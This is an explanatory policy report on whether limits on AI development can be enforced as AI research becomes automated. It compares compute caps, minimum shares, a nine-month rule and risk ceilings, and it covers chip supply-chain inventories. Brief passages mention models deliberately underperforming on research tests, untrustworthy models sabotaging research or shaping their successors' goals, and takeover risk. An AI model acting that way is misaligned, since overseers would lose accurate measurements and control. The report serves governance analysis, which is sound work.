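# When an AI Slowdown Can Be Enforced: Before, During and After the Automation of AI Research

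## What enforcing a slowdown means, and the three stages compared

An AI slowdown is any binding limit that delays advances in AI capabilities. Such a limit might cap the size of the largest training runs, cut the supply of specialised chips, or ban some kinds of research. A pause is a slowdown that stops these advances entirely. The idea has gained support because frontier companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use their own AI systems to build the next ones. According to the American think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of such companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

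Whether anyone could enforce a slowdown is a separate question from whether it would be good, and the answer depends on timing. The same rule can be easy to enforce at one point in AI's development and impossible at another. For example, a rule might forbid companies to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. While human researchers find improvements slowly, a company that wants a much better model has to run a very large data centre for months, which is hard to hide. Once AI systems do the research, the same company might find a way to reach the capability the rule was meant to prevent with a fraction of the computation, in a building nobody is watching, in which case the rule would no longer stop anything important.

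### Compute, algorithms and data

AI progress has three main inputs. Compute is the computing power that companies use to build and run AI, and it comes from specialised chips. Algorithms are the methods for turning compute into capability. Data is what models learn from: text from the internet, demonstrations by experts and, increasingly, material that other models produce. A common shorthand, which the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra uses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), combines compute and algorithms into one quantity:

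effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency here measures how much more researchers can get from each unit of compute by using better methods. If a limit freezes training compute and researchers then double efficiency, effective compute still doubles.

Chips are the input that inspectors can count. They are physical and expensive, only a few firms can make the best ones, and large collections of them need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Their supply also changes slowly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hardware improvements typically wait on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles, whereas a company can put a software improvement to work almost at once. An algorithm has none of these properties. Someone can carry it out of a laboratory in a file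 or in their head, and the original owner still has it. Data is nearly as easy to copy, and in mathematics and coding, models now generate much of their own by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that succeed.

Human research labour is hard to verify because nobody can inventory insight. When AI systems do the research, the labour runs on chips, so a count of chips is partly a count of researchers. This helps inspectors to some extent, but even a small undeclared stock of chips could do a lot of research. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs.

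### Five tests of enforceability

Enforceability is the likelihood that someone will detect a breach and respond to it before the violator gains much from it. It depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can anyone see a breach? A hall full of chips leaves traces in purchase records and electricity use. A change to a training method may leave none outside the company.
2. Can they see it in time? An inspection that finds last year's forbidden training run may come after the company has copied the finished model elsewhere.
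3. Can anyone respond? Somebody needs the legal authority or the practical means to stop the work: to cut off chips, shut down a site, impose penalties.
4. How much does the violator gain in the meantime? The gain might be a slightly better product or it might be a decisive military lead.
5. Is anyone willing to act? A government may see a breach clearly, have the power to stop it, and still prefer to look away because the violator is an ally, an employer or a dangerous enemy.

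Doing well on four of these generally does not make up for failing on the remaining one. Gain is a partial exception, because slow detection does little harm if breaking the rule brings almost nothing.

A violator's gain from a hidden project depends on how long the project runs and how fast AI advances there. If inspectors need six months to notice the project and their government needs three more to close it, the violator gets nine months. At AI's historical pace, that yields nine months of progress. If AI advances 1.9 times as fast, a figure discussed below, the same delay yields about seventeen months of progress, making the limit less enforceable even though the inspectors are just as good at their job.

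Gain also affects other governments' will to act, but the direction is unclear. Chan and colleagues describe a state that uses very rapid AI progress to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and they note that this prospect could push rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action. High stakes could therefore make other governments quicker to respond, or make a response too dangerous to attempt if the violator has already pulled ahead.

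### One government, or several

Enforcing a slowdown on a government's own companies is quite different from enforcing one between rival states. A government at home can demand records, send inspectors, question employees under oath, protect whistleblowers and fine or close a company that refuses. Its main weaknesses are that it may not know what companies are doing and may not be willing to act. Chan and colleagues observe that companies use their newest systems internally first, so substantial automation of research could happen without outsiders noticing. They also find that current reporting laws either do not cover internal research use or do not specify what companies must report. New laws can fix much of this. IFP's proposals include transparency legislation and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI.

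No such authority exists between rival states. Neither government can order the other's companies to submit to inspection, so each depends on what the other agrees to show and on what its own intelligence agencies can find out. Where they would use courts and regulators at home, they have to rely on verification, meaning methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping to a limit. Much of the technology for this has yet to be built. IFP's proposals include hardware testbeds, prize competitions, a first fully verifiable data centre, and means for intelligence agencies to monitor compute without the other side's cooperation. Responding to a violation is also harder, since the available penalties are measures such as trade restrictions and threats.

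The fifth test connects the two problems. A government will hesitate to hold back its own companies if it thinks a rival is racing ahead, and companies make the same argument about one another. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow or pause only if rival laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, arguing that a halt by one company would only change who leads. A country could therefore have ample power to enforce a limit at home but be unwilling to use it because it can't verify what is happening abroad.

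### Before, transition and after

The three stages that matter for enforcement differ in who does the research. Before automation, people do most of it, whatever tools they use. During the transition, AI does a large and growing share. After automation, AI designs, runs and interprets nearly all experiments, and people at most set goals and supervise.

Two milestones from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, help to mark the boundaries. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher is a much higher bar. A company that had reached it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI (Lifland,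 Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The difference between the two is mostly what researchers call research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running and whether a failed result points to a bug or a bad idea. The transition begins roughly as companies approach the Automated Coder and ends with the superhuman AI researcher.

The milestones can only be dated roughly, because they describe choices that no company will actually face, so outsiders have to infer them from indirect measures such as how much faster programmers work. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding twice as fast, whereas an Automated Coder would make it about twenty times as fast. He assumed that the speedup minus one doubles every five months, so going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. But the starting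 value was very uncertain. An Anthropic staff survey from April implied a fourfold speedup, while a METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR itself thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

AI also improves faster at some skills than at others. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers, but when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. AI already beats people at some fairly open-ended work. IFP reports that Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on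 one unsolved problem in AI safety, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time. A company could pass the Automated Coder milestone and still be some way from the other milestone, or pass both within months.

Automation begins to affect enforcement before the milestones are reached. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. That acceleration matters more to an enforcer than full automation does, because once research speeds up, a violator can make more progress between breach and response, even if thousands of people still work on the research.

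### Where things stand in December 2026

AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

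The code figure is less informative, because research involves more than writing code. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 26% figure is closer to how the stages are defined, because it covers whole pieces of work. But it is also the company's own number, and such a steep rise over five months may partly reflect people getting used to delegating. Still, a quarter of the work is a large share.

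The best outside evidence on how this affects the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The central measurement uses an index that combines scores from many tests, most of them with clear right answers. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The yearly gain on the index rose from about 15 points to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

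METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when the speedup began in late 2025. If that guess is right, AI contributes 80% of the extra 0.9, which alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues derive the same figure from the report.

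The 1.9 is better supported than the 80%. It rests on a published curve, though other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The 80% is explicitly a guess, and readers cannot check it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of model training.

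There is also contrary evidence. According to IFP, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress with its own benchmark index, had seen no recent speedup in general AI capabilities as of August 2026. Its index did begin to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, which Epoch AI linked to the arrival of reasoning models, which learn through large amounts of trial and error to work through problems in steps. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's thread begun in 2024, challenges METR's reading. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later, in which case its acceleration is a one-off catch-up that has little to do with AI systems doing research.

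This would explain why one company's curve bends while the industry's does not. It fits less well with METR's attribution, which METR made after seeing internal data that nostalgebraist could not see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration is clear only when the index includes unreleased internal models, and Epoch's August figures came before METR's assessment. Some acceleration from AI seems likely, but its size is much less certain, and a figure well below 1.7 would not be surprising.

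The forecasts lean heavily on the same evidence. In August the AI Futures Project's median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland), on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. In November, after METR's report, all the authors of the update expected a superhuman AI researcher some time in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Behind the headline, Lifland and colleagues report several methods with rather different results:

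| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's reported levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff members' own estimates of their speedup | Mid-2028 |

If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the speedup, the dates near the top of the table lose most of their support. The group also now thinks AI has reached a pace to which it had given less than a 4% chance, even in its most aggressive model. A government should not rely only on a forecast that moves this far in three months to identify the current stage.

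Direct observation is not easy either. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the earlier rate of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So even a cooperative company, with outside experts reading its private data, could not say with confidence whether it had crossed a threshold it had set itself.

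Anthropic has entered the transition, judged by who does the work, and is still near its start. OpenAI and Google say they use AI in almost every part of their research, but the statements Chan and colleagues quote include no comparable percentages. Developers further behind may well still be in the stage before the transition. A limit that covers all of them has to be enforceable against companies at different stages at once.

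## Choosing a limit that inspectors can check

A limit on AI development has to apply to something measurable. Governments would ideally limit danger or, failing that, capability, but both are hard to measure. Compute is much easier to measure, so most proposals limit it in some form, although it is an imperfect stand-in. The options below are ordered roughly from the easiest to measure to the closest to what governments care about.

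To compare them, suppose a company has 100 units of compute. It uses 30 to serve customers and 70 for research, including 7 for the final training runs of the models it releases. Epoch AI estimated roughly these proportions for OpenAI's spending in 2024. They may have changed since, because OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, around three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

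### Caps on the size of a training run

The simplest limit is a maximum number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, for training any one model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a detailed version. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than people until it can be made safe. Their draft agreement has three lines:

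- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans training runs.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, data and planned FLOP in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing.
- For models that existed before the agreement, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP.

Nobody needs permission for training that uses less than 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the upper limit low to leave a margin for gains in algorithmic efficiency. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times as much compute as that limit allows. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP. Serious breaches also take a lot of hardware. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025,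 would reach the lower threshold in a week but take two years to reach the upper one.

The cap is less effective when capability comes from somewhere other than one large initial training run. Post-training (further training of an existing model) can add a lot of capability with relatively little compute, which is a good reason to give it a separate, lower limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so an agreement can't stop people from using them and can only try to prevent large improvements. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists other ways around a cap, including reusing parts of existing models and expanding a small model into a larger one. A developer could also split a long run into several short ones, unless inspectors add up all the compute that went into a model.

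Heavier inference is harder to deal with because it involves no extra training. A model can reason about a problem for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it does more computation when someone uses it. The EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 training FLOP, sets no threshold for inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that with many techniques, more inference eventually stops helping, which limits how much a small model can improve. It also suggests covering every model above 10^26 FLOP, plus those above about 10^24 that developers have trained to benefit from heavy inference. Inspectors would then have to judge the purpose of post-training as well as count operations.

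Training compute does not always rise from one model to the next, either. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, so a cap just below GPT-4.5's total would have allowed GPT-5, the more capable model. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to return to larger runs, so GPT-5 may be an exception.

A training cap directly affects at most 7 of the company's 100 units. If the cap halves the final runs, the company can move the spare 3.5 units to experiments and still use 70 for research.

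These caps work best before automation. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments have to control inference as well as training, because running it could produce better algorithms that make up for the missing hardware. Anthropic's models already do a large share of its research, so part of the period the draft was designed for may be over.

### Caps and taxes on research compute

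A cap on all the compute a company uses for research covers much more than a cap on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers, were 12.3% and 22.6% over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, generating data and training models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations. If experiments got half as many operations per dollar, final runs would still account for only about 18% of OpenAI's research operations.

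*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, proposes a yearly cap on each company's research compute, a progressive tax below the cap that spares small companies, and a separate cap on single training runs. Suppose a company uses 70 units of compute for research and the research cap is 35. It would have to halve its research and either sell the other 35 units to customers or leave them idle. Without the cap on single runs, it could still put all 35 research units into one run five times as large as its previous training runs combined. A company with an approved safety case, meaning a structured argument that its work is safe enough, would get a higher research cap.

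A tax requires the same measurements as a cap and gives a weaker guarantee. felipecalerof favours taxes for harms that grow gradually and caps for dangers that may appear suddenly, but accepts that a tax slows companies less as they become willing to pay more for compute. Automation would probably speed this up, because if automated researchers become very productive, a company may pay a rate that would have deterred it a year earlier.

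Inspectors can estimate a company's research compute by subtracting what it uses to serve customers from its total. The obvious way to cheat is to label research as serving customers. This gets easier as AI takes over research, because AI labour is inference, and the chips doing it may look much like chips answering customers. A company could also split into several legal entities, each with its own cap. Some uses, such as generating synthetic data, are hard to classify even when everyone is honest. The blogger would count any compute that a company controls and whose output benefits its research, including failed runs. That seems the right principle, but inspectors would need good access to internal records to apply it.

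Giving every company the same cap is also a problem, because only the leaders would have to slow down. Their followers would then catch up, and ideas would continue to spread between companies.

Research caps look most useful during the transition, when they limit how many automated researchers and experiments a company can run. They still limit both after automation, but each unit of compute produces more and better research as AI improves, so governments would have to keep lowering the caps to get the same effect.

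### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A government could instead specify what companies must do with most of their compute. This is the main idea in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. In the example, capabilities research falls from 70 units of compute to 5, while compute that earns money from customers rises from 30 to 70.

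Third-party auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the shares. They would have to look at more than the number of chips serving customers, because a company could get an outside firm to generate training data and sell it back, or train on its own records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both. A research subsidiary could also pose as a customer, so auditors would need to know who the customers are.

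The safety share is hard to enforce for a different reason: most research contributes to both safety and capabilities, and a regulator cannot easily separate them. The proposed answer is to make companies publish the research done with this share. A company that secretly used it to improve capabilities would then pay the full cost and hand the results to its competitors. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant to frontier models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start at about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share only once the policy seemed to produce more safety progress than capabilities progress.

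The group ran its forecasting model on the 70% and 25% minimums, starting at the Automated Coder milestone. It assumed that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so the company in the example would in effect have 10 units for capabilities research. The group concludes that the rule would provide much more time during an intelligence explosion, but that most of the extra time would come while AI is still relatively weak. It considers this a serious defect, because time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research. Starting the rule earlier would delay the Automated Coder but add less time after it.

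One likely reason is that a fixed share of compute supports more research as AI improves. If a company's compute could support the equivalent of millions of expert researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimated, 5% of it would still support the equivalent of at least 50,000. The minimums therefore seem best suited to the transition. The government could turn them into a near-total stop by raising the customer share to 100%, with any compute that customers did not want left idle. Even then, companies could stockpile data, and human researchers could keep making inference more efficient.

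The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a conditional version. Governments would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. They would encourage a company to move compute and staff to customers, new applications or safety work only after it passed such a threshold. This gives up less if the dangers never appear, and IFP notes that AI could still advance much faster than it does today. But somebody has to notice that a company has passed the threshold, so the rule is hard to enforce for the same reasons as a ceiling on capability.

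### Letting only older models assist research

Another AI Futures Project proposal restricts which AI systems may do research, without limiting compute. Companies would have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it to conduct or assist AI research. They could sell the model to customers immediately, so the public would probably have it before their own researchers did. The delay would also postpone any chance for an untrustworthy model to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

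Without the rule, a company can put a new model to work on the next one as soon as training ends. Suppose building that next model takes three months. The rule's nine-month wait makes each round of AI improving AI take twelve months, four times as long. If better AI later cuts the building time to three weeks, each round takes nearly ten months with the wait, about fourteen times as long as without it. The same wait therefore slows progress by a larger factor when progress would otherwise be faster. The real slowdown would be smaller than these figures, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

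The group's modelling supports the same conclusion. Compared with minimum shares of compute, the nine-month rule leads to faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. People who doubt that automation will speed research up much might also accept the rule, since they would expect to lose very little by it.

The company in the example keeps its 70 units for research and can run as many copies of an old model as they allow. The easiest way to cheat might be to give an old model new abilities. Developers keep adjusting models after release, and a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objected that it would be quite difficult to say when training ends. If every small update restarted the nine months, companies would have to work with faults they already knew how to fix. But if updates did not count, a company could use post-training to give an old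 model the abilities of a new one.

Auditors would also have to examine what AI systems are doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error, ideally with exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring. It may be feasible for large projects that run thousands of AI agents, but it is much less feasible for a researcher who asks the newest model for advice on an experiment and types the answer in by hand.

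The rule matters little before automation and much more from the middle of the transition onwards. After automation, it could still prevent the fastest feedback, but that is also when a company would gain the most from secretly using its newest model.

### Ceilings on capability or risk

A ceiling on measured capability comes closer to what governments want to control. Testers could combine scores from many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, and governments could require companies to stop or slow down at a certain level. But testers can measure a model only after it exists, which weakens enforcement. By then the company may use it secretly or lose it to thieves.

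Companies could also train models to do badly on purpose on tests of research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model further training on research tasks, which may bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of cheating. But auditors may run out of good tests. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who says METR cannot evaluate models' autonomy beyond 13 hours.

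Testing also takes staff and time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate frontier models before release. The Center could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the Center evaluated every new model on time. A check before release would also come too late to affect a model's internal use in research.

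A ceiling on assessed risk targets the danger most directly. In the AI Futures Project's version, several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below, for example, 1% a month. Unlike a compute cap, the ceiling would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving.

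The 1% comes from an illustration. The group supposes that going at full speed from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Three companies running a 1% risk each month for 18 months produce a total of about 42%:

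1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42

However, a slowdown is meant to make the period longer than 18 months. If it lasted 30 months, the same ceiling would permit a total risk of about 60%. A government that chose a monthly ceiling would have to lower it as the slowdown went on, or limit the total risk.

Even the 1% is very high by ordinary safety standards. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. More importantly for enforcement, nobody can check an estimate of 1% against experience. METR and Anthropic were unsure even about research speed, which is far easier to measure. Companies would press assessors for lower numbers, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. As the AI Futures Project points out, a bribe to overlook forbidden compute use is easier to expose, because the rule is clearer.

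Mowshowitz is nevertheless most interested in requiring safety cases, possibly along with a minimum share for safety research. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the best way to reduce risk. For enforcement, risk ceilings seem better as an addition to a compute limit during the transition, while companies cooperate and assessors can still follow the research. They would be most valuable after automation, but assessors would then have to forecast the behaviour of systems that might change completely within weeks.

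### What happens when a company buys more chips

The rules have very different effects as a company's compute grows. The table shows how much compute the company in the example could use for capabilities research under each rule, first with 100 units and then with 300, if it kept the same proportions wherever the rule allowed.

| Rule | With 100 units | With 300 units |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 210 |
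| Cap on single training runs | 70, with no run above the cap | 210, with no run above the cap |
| Research cap of 35 units | 35 | 35 |
| Minimum shares of 70% and 25% | 5, or 10 counting help from safety research | 15, or 30 counting help from safety research |
| Nine-month rule | 70, with only older AI assisting | 210, with only older AI assisting |
| Risk ceiling | Whatever keeps assessed risk below the ceiling | Whatever keeps assessed risk below the ceiling |

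The minimum shares are at first the strictest of the compute rules with fixed numbers, but they loosen as the company grows. If its compute tripled every year, the effective 10 units would pass the original 70 in less than two years. The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares in response to capability measurements, and growth this fast would require frequent adjustments. An absolute cap on research compute doesn't loosen with growth, but the company gives up more each year by complying, so it has more reason to cheat or lobby for repeal.

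### Whether compute caps would slow much progress

Sceptics object that compute caps may leave most progress untouched. In the example, 63 of the 70 research units never go into a final training run, and researchers find most better methods using those 63. A cap on single runs could let governments believe they had slowed AI down while capabilities kept growing at nearly the old pace. GPT-5's smaller training budget suggests this worry is realistic.

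In reply, felipecalerof mostly agrees with the objection but argues that researchers can make many discoveries only at large scale. Training models to reason would not have worked meaningfully on a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, however many experiments people ran. Researchers also need frontier-sized runs to find out whether new training methods work. A cap on those runs would therefore slow some algorithmic progress too.

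This reply is convincing for methods that nobody has yet tried at scale, but less so for methods that already work. Researchers can refine those in smaller experiments, and Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Researchers now have many proven methods to refine, so a cap on single runs would probably slow progress noticeably but let much of it continue. A cap on total research compute answers the objection better because it also covers the smaller experiments. Scher and colleagues go further and combine their training caps with a ban on some kinds of research.

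### Combining limits

No single limit is both easy to check and well targeted at every stage, so there is a good case for combining them. The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest, a temporary pause, then move to either minimum shares or the nine-month rule, and eventually to risk ceilings. It believes the US government could already impose at least one of these limits with little preparation.

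One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals argued that no existing federal statute mentions compute allocation or capability caps, and that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Others pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it just when an audit threatened to restrict training. Auditors would need a legal right to enter AI companies, similar to the one bank examiners have, for any of these limits to bind a company that no longer wanted to cooperate.

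Rival states have fewer limits to choose from. Neither side is likely to trust the other's risk assessments or let foreign auditors read its researchers' conversations with AI systems. The AI Futures Project warns that if governments reached an agreement without preparing for it, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because inspectors could confirm little else. Limits on compute are more promising, but they require a reliable count of all the compute each side has. If a company declares 100 units and has another 50 elsewhere, it can comply with every percentage limit in the agreement and still do unrestricted research on the undeclared chips.

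## Counting and locating the chips

Inspectors can look for undeclared chips by comparing the number of chips that factories have shipped with the number that owners have declared, and investigating the difference. This is possible because very few companies can make AI chips. Inspectors can also search for the buildings where undeclared chips are running. This works well for the largest sites but badly for small ones, which become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

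### Where the supply chain is narrow

Making the most advanced chips requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to etch tiny features onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to raise that capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85. Each machine weighs about 165 tons, so governments could track where every new one goes.

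Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but have TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufacture them. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Its share of all contract chipmaking was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That share is lower because contract chipmaking includes simpler chips, which many other firms can make.

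AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Three companies make almost all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, so the same three firms now divide the market more evenly.

The best places to count chips are the production steps that serve almost nobody except AI companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers bought nearly all high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. They also take 80 to 85% of TSMC's capacity for joining memory to processors. But they used only about 11% of leading-edge silicon wafers, which also go into phones and personal computers. A secret order for 100,000 AI chips might therefore go unnoticed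 among wafer orders but would be much harder to hide in the memory makers' accounts. Each type of chip needs a known amount of memory, so memory deliveries cap the number of chips anyone can build.

That ceiling holds only if inspectors also count memory in storage. In December 2024, just before new US export rules took effect, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers. An H100 uses five stacks and Nvidia's newer chips use eight, so that shipment could supply roughly 0.9 to 1.4 million AI chips.

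The main gap in the count is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025. China is also trying to build its own EUV machines and aims to produce chips with them by 2028, although sources quoted by Tom's Hardware consider 2030 more realistic.

### Who holds the world's compute

Analysts usually measure the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, which convert every chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million to Google, or roughly a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a total nearer 20 million at the end of 2025.

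Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of it in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. The records of these five companies, all subject to US law, would therefore cover most of the world's AI chips.

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, and SpaceX rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or around 30% of the world total. An inventory that covered only frontier laboratories would miss the other 70%, much of which could train or run frontier models if someone rented it for that purpose.

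Customs and production records summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling. But the ownership figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as well as smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may make up a third of China's total, which could explain much of the difference between the two figures.

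China's share is higher when measured by electricity, at about 11% according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. This is probably because Chinese chips use more power for the same amount of computation, which should also make a Chinese site of a given capability slightly easier to find. However, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese systems as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and public information about China's computing infrastructure is poor.

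### Building an inventory

**Production and sales records** are the starting point for counting chips. Five designers account for the large majority of AI computing capacity, and Nvidia alone accounts for over 66%. Outsiders can estimate sales from company accounts, analysts and the press, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Its estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon, which discloses less.

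That is good enough to compare countries but far too rough to find a hidden project. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, a 1% error is 200,000 of them. Governments could do much better by requiring manufacturers to hand over serial numbers and delivery addresses. But Nvidia often delivers to companies that assemble servers, and the chips may change hands several times before anyone switches them on, so records of first sales give a reliable count of the chips but are a much less reliable guide to where they are.

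**Owner declarations** fill in the locations. They are easy to check for chips that owners admit to having. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips at one site but has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The same test can't find chips that nobody declared. To find those, inspectors have to match declarations against production records, which is hardest for smaller owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to an "Other" category for which it has no full breakdown. Chips in joint ventures may also go undeclared, because several companies may have a claim to them and each may assume that another has reported them.

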